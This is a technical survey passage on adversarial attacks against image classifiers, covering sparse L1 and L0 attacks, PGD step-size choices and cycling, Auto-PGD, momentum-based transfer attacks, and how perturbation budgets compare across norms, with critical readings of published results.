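The 14.29% threshold is 112 of 784 pixels, the same as the attack's cap. In the last experiment, people read the altered digits about as well as the originals when θ was between −0.7 and +0.7, and correct readings fell to about 90% at −1 and +1. A smaller amplitude makes the digits easier to read but requires altering more pixels.

The study is good evidence that people can still read the altered digits, but it does not support the paper's stronger claim that people cannot perceive the changes, because neither question was about whether an image looked altered. The number of participants is also unclear, since the paper reports a total of 349 but the three groups add up to 461. Some people may have taken part more than once.

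### Sharing an L1 step among the largest gradients

The exact L1 step, which changes only the dimension with the largest gradient, is slow on a deep network because every step requires a full gradient computation. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and an attack that needs to change 100 of them takes at least 100 steps.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019) introduced an attack called SLIDE, which changes many dimensions at once, in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. It selects the dimensions whose gradients are at or above a chosen percentile q in absolute value and moves each by the same amount in the direction of its gradient's sign. If k dimensions are selected and the step has an L1 size of α, each moves by α/k. The attack then projects the result back into the L1 budget.

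For the gradient g = (5, −4, 3, 1, −0.5, 0.2), with α = 0.6 and k = 3, the first three components are the largest in magnitude, so the step is (0.2, −0.2, 0.2, 0, 0, 0). To first order, it raises the loss by 0.2 × (5 + 4 + 3) = 2.4. Putting all 0.6 into the first dimension would raise the loss by 3.0, and moving all six dimensions by 0.1 would raise it by 1.37. The top-3 step gives up a fifth of the best possible gain but makes progress in three dimensions with one gradient computation.

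Equal shares are the exact solution to a slightly different problem, in which the tester limits the step's L1 size to α and the change in any one dimension to α/k. The best first-order step changes the dimension with the largest gradient by the full α/k, then does the same for the next largest, and reaches the L1 limit after exactly k dimensions. With k = 1 this is the exact L1 step, and with k = n it is the sign step. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) applies the same pair of limits to the whole perturbation and reports that varying the limit per dimension reveals differences in attack success that a test with only an L1 limit misses.

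The choice of k matters, and researchers have chosen very different values. Tramèr and Boneh tested their attack, SLIDE, on undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 models for up to 1,000 steps. With a suitable q, it raised the loss far more than the single-dimension step did. SLIDE was about as strong as EAD, a slower attack that minimises a mixture of L1 and L2 size. On a CIFAR-10 model trained against L∞ attacks, accuracy was 19.4% under SLIDE and 17.6% under EAD.

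When adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs, used a fixed q, the model learned to resist perturbations made with that q but did not become robust in general. Tramèr and Boneh therefore drew q at random between 80% and 99.5% for each attack, which on CIFAR-10 means between about 15 and 614 dimensions.

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, instead drew k at random between 5 and 20. On CIFAR-10 they used α = 1 and a budget of 12, so each selected value moved by α/k, or between 0.05 and 0.2, per step. They found that the randomness helped reduce gradient masking, where a model's gradients mislead the attack even though the model isn't robust.

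A CIFAR-10 model that Maini and colleagues trained only against this attack kept 69.1% accuracy under it, but only 8.4% under the Pointwise Attack, which uses no gradients. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) hypothesize that such failures occur because the usual L1 attacks all change a similar number of dimensions, so training never covers other perturbations within the budget. They also tested different values of k for SLIDE and found that changing 1% of the dimensions worked best on average on CIFAR-10, although the best value differed between classifiers.

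### When a pixel has little room left

On images, the box constraint prevents an attack from using the whole L1 budget on a single dimension. For example, a common budget for CIFAR-10 is 12, but a pixel at 0.9 can rise by only 0.1.

Croce and Hein derived the best step under both constraints. Define the room zᵢ as the distance that dimension i can move in the helpful direction, which is 1 − xᵢ if its gradient is positive and xᵢ if it is negative. The step then works as follows:

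1. Sort the dimensions by the absolute value of the gradient, largest first.
2. Move each in turn by its full room zᵢ, in the direction of its gradient's sign.
3. When the remaining budget is smaller than the next dimension's room, spend what is left there and stop.

Suppose the six-dimensional gradient above belongs to pixels at (0.9, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and the budget is 0.6. The first pixel rises by 0.1 and the second falls by 0.4, which leaves 0.1 of the budget for the third. The step is (0.1, −0.4, 0.1, 0, 0, 0).

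| Step with an L1 size of 0.6 | Gain if the box is ignored | Gain after clipping to the box |
|---|---|---|
| First pixel only | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Top three pixels, 0.2 each | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| All six pixels, 0.1 each | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Croce and Hein's step | – | 2.4 |

The single-pixel step goes from best to worst. Earlier attacks only partly solved the problem that an attack can keep trying to push the same pixel out of its allowed range. SLIDE skips a pixel once it has reached the edge of that range, and Maini and colleagues allow only moves that stay within it.

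The corrected step no longer has a fixed amplitude. It moves every pixel it changes, except possibly the last, to the end of its range, as the saliency-map attack does with θ = +1. For pixels distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, Croce and Hein show that the step changes more than 2ε dimensions on average over the usual range of budgets. Such a pixel can move one half on average before it reaches the end of its range, so a budget of 12 should be enough to change about 24 dimensions.

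They found a similar flaw in the projection. Earlier L1 attacks projected a point onto the L1 budget and then clipped it to the box, which can leave part of the budget unused. For example, suppose two pixels are at 0.9 and 0.5, the budget is 0.4, and a step raises both by 0.4. The L1 projection reduces the changes to 0.2 each, and clipping then cuts the first to 0.1, for a total of 0.3. The exact projection onto both constraints gives changes of 0.1 and 0.3, which use the whole budget, and it takes essentially no longer to compute.

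Croce and Hein's attack, l1-APGD, uses the exact projection but not the corrected step, because changing about 24 values out of 3,072 at a time would be too slow for an attack with 100 steps. Like SLIDE, it divides each step equally among k dimensions, but it lets k vary. It starts with k at a fifth of all dimensions and, at regular intervals, resets it to two thirds of the number of dimensions changed in the best perturbation so far. By the final steps k had fallen to around 2ε on average, close to the theoretical figure, although the attack does not require this.

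The main comparison used 12 CIFAR-10 models, 1,000 test images, a budget of 12 and 100 steps. On 11 of the models, accuracy was lower under l1-APGD than under any other attack compared. On those 11, it was between 1.4 and 11.7 percentage points lower than under SLIDE. On a model trained against L2 attacks, for instance, accuracy was 35.1% under SLIDE and 30.2% under l1-APGD. With more computation, Croce and Hein's full set of attacks reduced accuracy to 7.6% on a model whose designers had reported 59.63%.

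The twelfth model had a defence that obscures its gradients. SLIDE reduced the model's accuracy to 33.3% and l1-APGD to 41.4%, while a random search that uses no gradients reduced it to 20.2%. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of the box from those of the adaptive k and step size. Giving SLIDE the exact projection improved it only slightly, so the adaptive settings probably account for much of the gap.

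### Counting changes instead of adding them up

The L0 count has no useful gradient for gradient descent. Changing a pixel by 0.3 instead of 0.2 leaves the count the same, so the derivative is zero. At the pixel's original value, the count jumps from 0 to 1 and has no derivative.

If the loss were linear, an L0 attack would still be easy. It would change the k dimensions with the largest product of gradient size and room, moving each to the end of its range. In the six-pixel example with k = 1, it would change the second pixel, where the product is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, rather than the first, where it is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. But a network's gradient can change a lot over such long moves. Finding the smallest L0 perturbation is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

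Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth approximation:

the sum of δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ) over all dimensions, with σ = 0.001

A dimension that hasn't changed adds 0 to the sum, and one that has changed a lot adds almost 1. A change of 0.01 adds about 0.09, a change of 0.03 adds 0.47, and a change of 0.3 adds 0.99. The slope is steep for small changes and nearly zero for large ones, so minimising the sum pushes small changes back towards zero and barely affects large ones.

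The attack minimises this sum, divided by the number of dimensions, plus a loss that is at least 1 while the label is correct and 0 once it is wrong. It therefore looks for a wrong label first and then removes changes, returning to the search whenever the label becomes correct again. Each round has four steps:

1. Divide the gradient by its largest component, so that the most sensitive dimension moves by the full step size (1 at the start) and the others in proportion.
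2. Clip the result to the box.
3. Reset to zero every change smaller than a threshold τ, which starts at 0.3.
4. Reduce the step size, then raise τ if the label is wrong and lower it if the label is correct.

The third step is needed because the smooth sum alone leaves many tiny changes, and each would count as much towards L0 as a large one. Suppose the six numbers in the earlier example give the direction that helps the attack. The first round would start with changes of (1, −0.8, 0.6, 0.2, −0.1, 0.04), the box would cut the first three to 0.1, −0.4 and 0.5, and the threshold would leave (0, −0.4, 0.5, 0, 0, 0). The pixel with the largest gradient stays unchanged because the box limits its change to 0.1, which is below the threshold. The threshold sets a minimum amplitude for the remaining changes but doesn't fix their amplitude.

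Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with 11 other sparse attacks on 18 models trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They used the same σ-zero settings throughout, with up to 1,000 steps, and report that σ-zero beat the others on success rate, perturbation size and efficiency.

Later work disputes that ranking for tests with a fixed budget. According to *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), σ-zero and PGD₀, an earlier attack that projects onto an L0 limit, leave 1.8 to 5.8 times as many images unbroken as sparse-AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. Part of the reason may be that σ-zero is a minimum-norm attack. The unit may matter too, since Cinà and colleagues counted each colour value separately in their own tests, while a pixel budget counts a change to all three values of a pixel as one change.

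Sparse-AutoAttack combines a random search called Sparse-RS with two versions of Sparse-PGD. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* calls Sparse-PGD the strongest white-box attack for a fixed pixel budget. Sparse-PGD splits the perturbation into magnitudes and a mask that marks which pixels may change, as *SegPAR* (2026) explains. Gradient steps adjust a continuous score for each pixel, and the mask selects the k pixels with the highest scores. One version updates the magnitudes only where the mask permits, while the other also uses gradients from pixels outside it. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) says these perturbations transfer poorly to other models, so a tester who computes them on a substitute model could overestimate the real model's robustness.

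Even the best gradient-based attack can miss many adversarial examples that a gradient-free attack finds. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports results on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, for attacks that can change up to 10 pixels. One model, trained against Sparse-PGD, had 67.0% accuracy on unaltered images and kept 56.8% and 58.0% under the two versions of that attack. Sparse-RS, a random search that uses no gradients, reduced its accuracy to 41.6%, and sparse-AutoAttack, which combines the attacks, did not lower it further. The model's training against Sparse-PGD may explain part of the gap. The paper also notes that random search is unusually effective on small images, so the gap should be narrower on large photographs. On another model, trained with a faster one-step method, Sparse-RS left 54.3% accuracy, the stronger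 version of Sparse-PGD left 54.4%, and sparse-AutoAttack left 52.2%.

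## Setting the step size and the number of steps

The most widely used L∞ attacks use a fixed step size, unlike σ-zero and l1-APGD, which change theirs as they run. A tester therefore has to choose the step size α and the number of steps T beforehand. A poor choice can make a model look more robust than it is.

### Two iterative attacks

The iterative sign method, often called I-FGSM, repeats the sign step and computes a new gradient each time. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, write it as

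xᵗ⁺¹ = xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)), with x⁰ = x and α = ε/T

If an attack takes T steps of size ε/T, no dimension can change by more than ε in total, so the attack stays within the L∞ budget without a projection.

PGD makes the same update but projects after every step, so the tester can choose α and T separately. It usually starts by adding a random number between −ε and ε to each dimension of the input.

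The projection keeps each pixel within both the budget and its valid range. If a pixel was originally 0.98 and ε is 0.03, its allowed range is 0.95 to 1, so a step to 1.01 ends at 1. The random start makes it useful to repeat the attack, because without it every run on a deterministic model would give the same result. The tester can then count the image as broken if any run succeeds.

### How far the steps can reach

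With α = ε/4, a dimension needs four steps to get from its original value to the edge of the budget, and eight to cross from one edge to the other. In general, these distances take ε/α and 2ε/α steps respectively, rounded up. Both figures are minimums, because a dimension needs more steps if its gradient changes sign along the way.

The iterative sign method takes T steps of size ε/T, so a dimension reaches the edge of the allowed range, ±ε, only if its gradient has the same sign at every step. With ten steps of ε/10, seven steps up and three down leave a dimension at 0.4ε.

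The same settings suit PGD even less. PGD's random start puts each dimension between 0 and 2ε away from the edge that would raise the loss most, so about half of the dimensions start too far away to reach that edge in ten steps. Tao and colleagues used these settings to compare attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. PGD fooled the attacked network on 98.7% of them, and the iterative sign method fooled it on 99.6%. The difference is only nine images, but it is in the direction expected from the distances above.

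In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) measured how attack success depends on the budget ε, using 16 steps of PGD over a wide range of ε. Some standard step sizes were too short for the perturbations to reach size ε, so the attack's effective budget was well below the intended one.

To choose a better α, they treated the gradient's sign in each dimension as a coin flip. After T coin-flip steps, a dimension is typically about α√T from where it started. Among d dimensions, the farthest is about Q times as far, where Q is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 1/d. Setting that distance equal to ε gives

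α = ε / (Q√T)

In practice they doubled the result. For an ImageNet image of 150,528 numbers, Q is about 4.36, so with 16 steps α is about ε/17, or ε/9 after doubling. They also doubled the corresponding L2 rule, α = ε/√T, which gives ε/2 for 16 steps.

The coin-flip assumption is crude, and Godfrey and colleagues call it almost certainly false. A dimension whose gradient keeps its sign reaches the edge in nine steps of the doubled size, so the rule leaves some room for reversals. But the rule is meant only to get the farthest dimension to the edge, which is enough to give the perturbation an L∞ size of ε. If the signs were coin flips, the doubled rule would leave a typical dimension at about 0.46ε.

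Their printed projection formula also wastes some of the budget. When any entry of the perturbation exceeds the limit ε, the formula scales down every entry until the largest one fits. With ε = 0.1, it turns a perturbation of (0.12, 0.06) into (0.1, 0.05), while ordinary clipping gives (0.1, 0.06).

A tester can catch the worst choices of step size and number of steps by comparing the size of the final perturbations with ε. If an attack fails and its perturbations are much smaller than ε, the failure is weak evidence that the model is robust.

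### Why a fixed step can cycle

Longer steps can instead cause the attack to repeat itself. Suppose PGD starts at the original image with α = ε/4 and clipping to the pixel range never changes the result. Each dimension of the perturbation is then one of nine multiples of ε/4, from −ε to ε. The number of possible perturbations is finite, so an attack that runs long enough must return to one it has already visited. If the attack is deterministic, it will compute the same gradient there and repeat the same steps forever.

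Clipping to the pixel range and random starts add more possible values, but the number stays finite. A CIFAR-10 image with nine values per dimension has more than 10²⁹⁰⁰ possible perturbations, so counting alone doesn't show that cycles matter in practice. Attacks cycle much sooner because most dimensions settle at the edge of the budget and only a few keep moving.

With a budget of 0.1 and a step size α of 0.025, a pixel whose gradient is always positive rises to +0.1, and the projection holds it there. For another pixel, the loss is highest at a change of +0.06. At +0.05 its gradient is positive, so the next step takes it to +0.075, where the gradient is negative and the following step takes it back. The pixel keeps alternating between these two values and never reaches +0.06. A smaller α would bring it closer to the peak, but it could still cycle.

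Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, used PGD's tendency to revisit perturbations to save computation. Their version stores a hash (a short numerical code) of each perturbation it visits and stops when a hash recurs or the model gives a wrong label. After a repeat, PGD would only retrace perturbations it has already tried, so stopping early gives the same measured robust accuracy as the full run.

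Doldo and colleagues tested 12 models from RobustBench with α = ε/4 and at most 1,000 steps per image. The savings below are relative to a version of PGD that already stopped when it succeeded. According to their paper, the standard implementations in three popular attack libraries keep running after they succeed.

| Dataset | Models | Steps saved by detecting cycles |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5 | 42%, 90%, 91%, 91%, 92% |
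| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 1.7%, 1.7%, 96%, 96% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 46%, 95%, 96% |

Most of the reported cycles are on the boundary of the budget and alternate between two points, though longer cycles were more common on the small CIFAR images than on ImageNet. On the two CIFAR-100 models with almost no savings, most of the images that the attack hadn't broken didn't cycle within 1,000 steps, and computing the hashes made the attack up to 2% slower.

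In these results, most of the 1,000 steps contributed little. On eight of the 12 models, the median unbroken image was in a detected cycle within 90 steps. When the attack succeeded, it took a median of two or three steps on every model. Three steps of ε/4 from the original image can't move any pixel by more than 0.75ε, so the attack broke at least half of these images without using the full budget of ε.

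When this attack enters a cycle, it has failed on that image, but an adversarial example may still exist. On Carmon2019, a CIFAR-10 model from RobustBench, fixed-step PGD left 62.01% of the test images correctly classified. AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, had already reduced the same model's accuracy to 59.53%. PGD therefore missed adversarial examples within the budget for roughly 250 of the 10,000 test images.

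If an attack stops when it reaches a cycle, the tester can use the remaining steps for another random start. Doldo and colleagues tried this on seven CIFAR models with 500 steps per image, and it lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points. Detecting cycles mainly saves computing time.

### Auto-PGD and the case against fixed steps

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) argues that a fixed step is the wrong design. It doesn't guarantee convergence even on convex problems, and results depend heavily on the value of α. The loss also tends to level off after a few steps, so a large T doesn't indicate a strong attack. Ordinary PGD also never checks whether it is making progress.

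Their replacement, Auto-PGD, is the attack behind the L1 version in the previous section. It starts with α = 2ε, the full width of the budget. A sign step of that length takes every dimension to the edge that its gradient favours, wherever it was before. Auto-PGD then adds momentum, which carries over part of the previous move:

z = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)))

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + 0.75(z − xᵗ) + 0.25(xᵗ − xᵗ⁻¹))

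At fixed checkpoints, the attack decides whether to halve α. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come at about steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves α if either condition holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The attack didn't halve α at the last checkpoint, and it hasn't found a higher loss since then.

After halving α, Auto-PGD returns to the point with the highest loss so far. If it halves α at each of the first four checkpoints, α is down to ε/8 by step 70. The long early steps search the whole perturbation budget, and the shorter later ones refine the best result. If the attack alternated between two points, such as +0.05 and +0.075, only half of its steps could raise the loss, so Auto-PGD would halve α at the next checkpoint.

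Croce and Hein tested Auto-PGD on 43 models trained to resist L∞ attacks. They compared it with six fixed-step versions of PGD, which used steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. With cross-entropy as the loss, Auto-PGD reduced robust accuracy more than the best of the six on 32 models. The comparison favored the fixed-step versions, because the best one could differ from model to model. Auto-PGD did worse mainly on models with misleading gradients, where the largest step, 2ε, worked best.

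Auto-PGD improved only modestly on the best single fixed-step version, which used momentum and α = ε/4. It left an average robust accuracy of 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the fixed-step version. Changing the loss had a larger effect. When Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with a loss based on ratios between differences in class scores, Auto-PGD's average fell to 48.53%. Their loss doesn't change when the model multiplies all its scores by a constant, whereas the gradient of cross-entropy can vanish. Testers will therefore probably gain more from trying a second loss than from tuning α.

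### Where the two accounts conflict

Doldo and colleagues agree that fixed steps can make PGD cycle but dispute that this weakens the attack. They compared fixed-step PGD with Auto-PGD on seven CIFAR models. Fixed-step PGD reduced robust accuracy further on five of them, and on four of those five the difference was 7 to 12 percentage points. They conclude that PGD is often the more powerful attack.

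At least one of those large gaps is hard to believe. For Carmon2019, they report a robust accuracy of 69.35% under Auto-PGD with five random starts. Croce and Hein had reported 61.74% at the same budget after a single run of 100 steps, also with cross-entropy. Both papers report 89.69% accuracy on unaltered images, so the model appears to be the same. Extra starts can only help an attack, so they shouldn't leave it 7.6 points weaker.

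The most likely explanation is a problem in how Doldo and colleagues ran Auto-PGD, perhaps in the way their code connected the attack to the models. They say they used an existing implementation without modification, but they don't discuss the discrepancy. If the same problem affected the other three models with gaps of this size, most of the evidence for their claim disappears. On the remaining three models, the attacks were within 1.3 points of each other, and Auto-PGD was stronger on two.

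On Carmon2019, Croce and Hein's figure for Auto-PGD is 0.27 points better than the fixed-step result of 62.01%. This fits the small average advantage in Croce and Hein's own tests. It is also compatible with the more practical part of Doldo and colleagues' argument, which is to run the faster fixed-step attack first and use slower attacks only on the images that survive it.

Their complaint about the original comparison is also fair, because a fixed-step attack that restarts whenever it cycles uses its steps better than one that restarts on a schedule. But restarting gained them at most 0.34 points, so it is unlikely to change the ranking on many models.

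### What the sign throws away

Both PGD and Auto-PGD use only the sign of each gradient component. Under L∞, this gives the best single step to first order, but the argument doesn't extend to a series of steps. If a pixel's gradient is large and positive at one step and tiny and negative at the next, the two sign steps cancel out, even though the first gradient was much stronger evidence about which way to move.

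Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, tested whether keeping the magnitude helps. They compared three ways of updating the perturbation δ, where g is the gradient at the altered input and "clip" limits each dimension to the range from −ε to ε:

- **Sign:** δ ← clip(δ) + α · sign(g)
- **Raw gradient:** δ ← clip(δ) + α · g
- **Unclipped raw gradient:** δ ← δ + α · g

In the unclipped version, δ is a running total that may far exceed the budget. The attack still clips a copy of δ before computing each gradient and before producing the final image, so the altered input always stays within the budget.

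Clipping after every step erases the size of earlier gradients. Suppose ε is 0.1 and a pixel receives a push of +0.3 followed by one of −0.05. If the attack clips after every step, the change in the pixel goes to 0.1 and then falls to 0.05. If the attack keeps an unclipped total and limits only the applied change to ε, the total goes to 0.3 and then 0.25, so the applied change stays at 0.1.

If the unclipped total starts at zero, it equals α times the sum of all the gradients so far. With a very large α, nearly every nonzero total would exceed the budget ε in magnitude, so the perturbation would be ε times the sign of that sum. The unclipped method therefore resembles a sign attack. It differs mainly in using the sign of the accumulated gradient instead of the current one, and in leaving dimensions with small totals with perturbations smaller than ε.

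Yang and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18, a common image network, that had gone through adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The budget was 8/255.

| Update | Robust accuracy after 1 step | After 3 steps | After 7 steps | Pixels at the bound after 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 65.51% | 46.74% | 43.19% | 86.9% |
| Raw gradient | 58.74% | 46.70% | 44.54% | 59.1% |
| Unclipped raw gradient | 55.65% | 45.14% | 42.88% | 70.6% |

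The first column makes the sign update look weaker than it is. The sign attack started at a random point, while the other two started at the original image. The researchers also tuned each step size for the final result. After seven steps, compared with the sign update, accuracy was 1.35 points higher with the raw gradient and 0.31 points lower with the unclipped version. On 10,000 test images, those gaps are about 135 and 31 images.

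With the raw gradient, many pixels stay near their original values because their gradients are tiny. Yang and colleagues attribute the advantage of using the gradient's sign to the larger changes it makes, and support this with a theorem for a small network with one hidden layer. The theorem only sets an upper limit on how much the loss can rise in one step. That limit grows with the size of the change, but this doesn't show that a larger change produces a larger rise.

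Their own results are also evidence against using the share of pixels at the bound as a measure of strength. The unclipped attack had fewer pixels at the bound than the sign attack but succeeded on more images. Pixels with small gradients add little to the loss, so leaving them short of the bound barely weakens the attack.

The pattern held on other models, with some exceptions. Yang and colleagues report 19 further combinations of model and budget on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, all with seven steps. The unclipped attack lowered accuracy more than the sign attack in 17 and tied in two, but the largest difference was 1.15 points. The ordinary raw gradient attack was weaker than the sign attack in 15, by up to 4.9 points, and stronger in four.

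These small differences are probably real, since results typically varied by less than 0.1 points over five runs with different random seeds. But few robustness claims depend on a third of a point, and the advantage over the sign attack nearly disappeared when Yang and colleagues increased the number of steps from 5 to 10 and 20. They also replaced the first two steps of a 100-step Auto-PGD attack with unclipped raw-gradient steps, which lowered accuracy by 0 to 0.33 points on 11 models.

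The sign update is also much easier to tune. Its step size α has a natural scale, ε, and the researchers searched only between 0.2ε and 2ε. For the raw gradient, they searched from 1 to at least 30,000, because input gradients are often very small and their size depends on the model and its confidence. In a test with dozens of steps, keeping the gradient's magnitude seems less useful than the easier tuning that comes from discarding it.

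### Rescaled gradients for attacks on other models

The choice of step size and number of steps matters more in a transfer attack, where the tester computes a perturbation on one model (the source) and tries it on others (the targets). Reaching the highest possible loss on the source may not help, because the last gains in loss can depend on details that the targets don't share.

Yang and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for ten steps with a budget of 8/255, then tested the altered images on DenseNet-121, a network of a different design. The sign attack fooled DenseNet-121 on 54.5% of the images, the unclipped raw gradient on 59.4%, and the ordinary raw gradient, which is clipped, on only 24.3%. Keeping the gradient's magnitude therefore doesn't help if clipping then removes much of it. On CIFAR-10, the unclipped method raised the success rate against DenseNet-121 from 65.7% to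 79.7%. Against adversarially trained models, it raised the success rate by only about 1 percentage point at this budget.

Tao and colleagues take a different approach and keep the gradient's history in the scale of each step. They start from an identity:

sign(gᵢ) = gᵢ / √(gᵢ²)

A sign step is a gradient step that divides each component gᵢ by its current magnitude, √(gᵢ²). Replacing gᵢ² with the average of its past and present values gives AdaGrad, a method originally developed for training models. Suppose a dimension has gradients of 1, 1, 1 and then 0.1. The average square is 0.7525, so the fourth step is (0.1/√0.7525)α, or about 0.12α, compared with α for a sign step. If the gradients are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and then 1, the fourth step is almost 2α. AdaGrad also shrinks all steps over time, in proportion to 1/√t.

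Their main method, AdaMI, applies this idea to momentum. It keeps a running vector m, and at each step multiplies the old value by a decay factor μ and adds the new gradient divided by its L1 norm. An older momentum attack, MI-FGSM, moves by α · sign(m). AdaMI instead uses

vᵢ ← βvᵢ + (1 − β)mᵢ², followed by a step of α · mᵢ/√vᵢ

With β = 0, vᵢ is mᵢ² and the step is again the sign of the momentum. A larger β gives more weight to earlier momentum, so a dimension whose momentum has become unusually small moves less. These scaling factors form the "momentum-based adaptive matrix" in the paper's title. The matrix is diagonal, so it stores only one number per input dimension.

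The perturbations were computed on a ResNet-34 with ten steps and a budget of 8/255. The table gives their success rates on this source model and two target models. It also gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the set of altered images with the set of originals and is lower when the two are more alike.

| Attack | ResNet-34 (source) | Inception-v3 | Swin-T | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
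| Iterative sign method | 99.6% | 20.6% | 13.5% | 11.7 |
| Auto-PGD | 99.6% | 20.8% | 11.5% | 10.5 |
| AdaGrad | 99.8% | 21.4% | 14.4% | 13.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 36.8% | 26.0% | 30.3 |
| AdaMI | 100% | 38.4% | 28.0% | 34.6 |
| NCS, a slower momentum attack | 100% | 62.8% | 49.5% | 60.7 |
| NCS with the adaptive matrix | 100% | 64.5% | 52.2% | 63.5 |

Momentum made a much larger difference than rescaling. On Inception-v3, MI-FGSM's success rate was 16 percentage points higher than the iterative sign method's, and the adaptive matrix added another 1.6. Auto-PGD's step control gave it no clear advantage on either target. A tester measuring how well a model withstands perturbations generated on another model therefore can't assume that the best white-box attack is the right choice.

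The adaptive matrix helped fairly consistently across the momentum attacks that Tao and colleagues tried, but a 1.6-point gain is only 16 of their 1,000 images. They also tuned β with both transfer and visibility in mind but used standard settings for the older attacks, which may account for some of the gain. Although every attack had the same L∞ budget, the adaptive versions of MI-FGSM and NCS had a higher FID than the originals, so some of the extra success came with more noticeable changes.

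Tao and colleagues also prove that AdaMI converges when the loss is concave over the allowed region, which rules out separate local peaks. Sign steps can fail to converge even then. Tao and colleagues justify assuming concavity on the grounds that the budget is small, but a network's loss can still curve in both directions within it. The proof addresses a real theoretical weakness of the sign step, but the transfer results are better evidence of how much that weakness affects attacks in practice.

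## Choosing a metric and budget for images

The choice of metric determines the kind of change that the model has to withstand. An L∞ budget on a photograph allows faint noise everywhere, as much on an empty sky as on the object to be recognised. An L2 budget lets an attack put most of the change where the gradient is strong and leave the rest of the picture almost unchanged. L1 and L0 budgets typically produce scattered pixels that differ strongly from their neighbours.

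### Converting budgets

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Changing each number by 8/255, or eight grey levels, gives an L2 length of 8/255 × √3,072 ≈ 1.74 and an L1 length of 8/255 × 3,072 ≈ 96.4.

An attack could instead concentrate those lengths in a few pixels. An L2 length of 1.74 is just enough to turn one black pixel white, which takes √3 ≈ 1.73. An L1 length of 96.4 is enough to turn a whole row of 32 black pixels white. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows neither change.

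The usual budgets are much smaller than these conversions. RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 under L∞ and at 0.5 under L2. Redgrave and Czajka (2025) also call 8/255 the typical choice in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*. For L1, papers often use 12.

| CIFAR-10 budget | Change per value if spread evenly | Largest change to a single value |
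|---|---|---|
| L∞, 8/255 | 8 grey levels | 8 grey levels |
| L2, 0.5 | 2.3 grey levels | about 127 grey levels |
| L1, 12 | 1 grey level | 255 grey levels |

None of these budgets allows every perturbation that another allows. Changing every value by eight grey levels gives a perturbation 3.5 times the L2 budget and eight times the L1 budget. Changing one value by 127 levels fits both of those budgets but is 16 times the L∞ limit. If a model keeps 60% accuracy under both L∞ and L2, that doesn't show it is equally robust to both, because the two figures are for different sets of perturbations.

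Using the same number in every metric makes the mismatch worse. An L∞ budget of 0.5 lets an attack turn any picture uniformly grey, because no value is more than 0.5 away from mid-grey. An L2 budget of 0.5 is the usual RobustBench setting, and an L1 budget of 0.5 is enough to change one colour value of one pixel by half its range.

An L2 budget of 0.5 is also much stricter on a larger image. Changing every colour value in a 224 by 224 pixel image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of 12.2.

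### Carlini and Wagner's three attacks

In 2016, Carlini and Wagner built one attack each for L2, L0 and L∞, and used them to break the distillation defence. All three look for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen label t. The L2 attack is the basis, and it minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( the largest Z(x′)ᵢ with i ≠ t, minus Z(x′)ₜ, or −κ )

Z is the vector of class scores before the softmax. With κ = 0, f reaches its minimum of zero once the target has the highest score, and a larger κ requires a more confident misclassification. The attack searches for the smallest constant c that still produces the target label, because with a large c the early steps move towards that label without regard to distance. To satisfy the box constraint, it writes each altered pixel as ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimises w.

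L0 has no useful gradient, so the L0 attack runs the L2 attack repeatedly on a shrinking set of pixels. After each run, it multiplies each pixel's change by its gradient to estimate how much that change contributed. It then fixes the least useful pixel at its original value, and stops when the L2 attack fails on the remaining pixels. The saliency-map attack instead starts with no altered pixels and adds more.

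L∞ is hard to minimize by gradient descent because only the largest change affects the norm, so each step reduces that change while the others can grow. If two pixels have changed by 0.5 and 0.499, the attack can keep alternating which change is larger without making progress. Carlini and Wagner replaced the norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ, which starts at 1 and shrinks by a tenth whenever all the changes are below it.

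With random target labels, the L0 attack needed to change an average of 16 pixels on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10, while the best version of the saliency-map attack needed to change 45 and 58. On ImageNet photographs, the L2 attack's average untargeted perturbation had a length of 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool, an earlier L2 attack.

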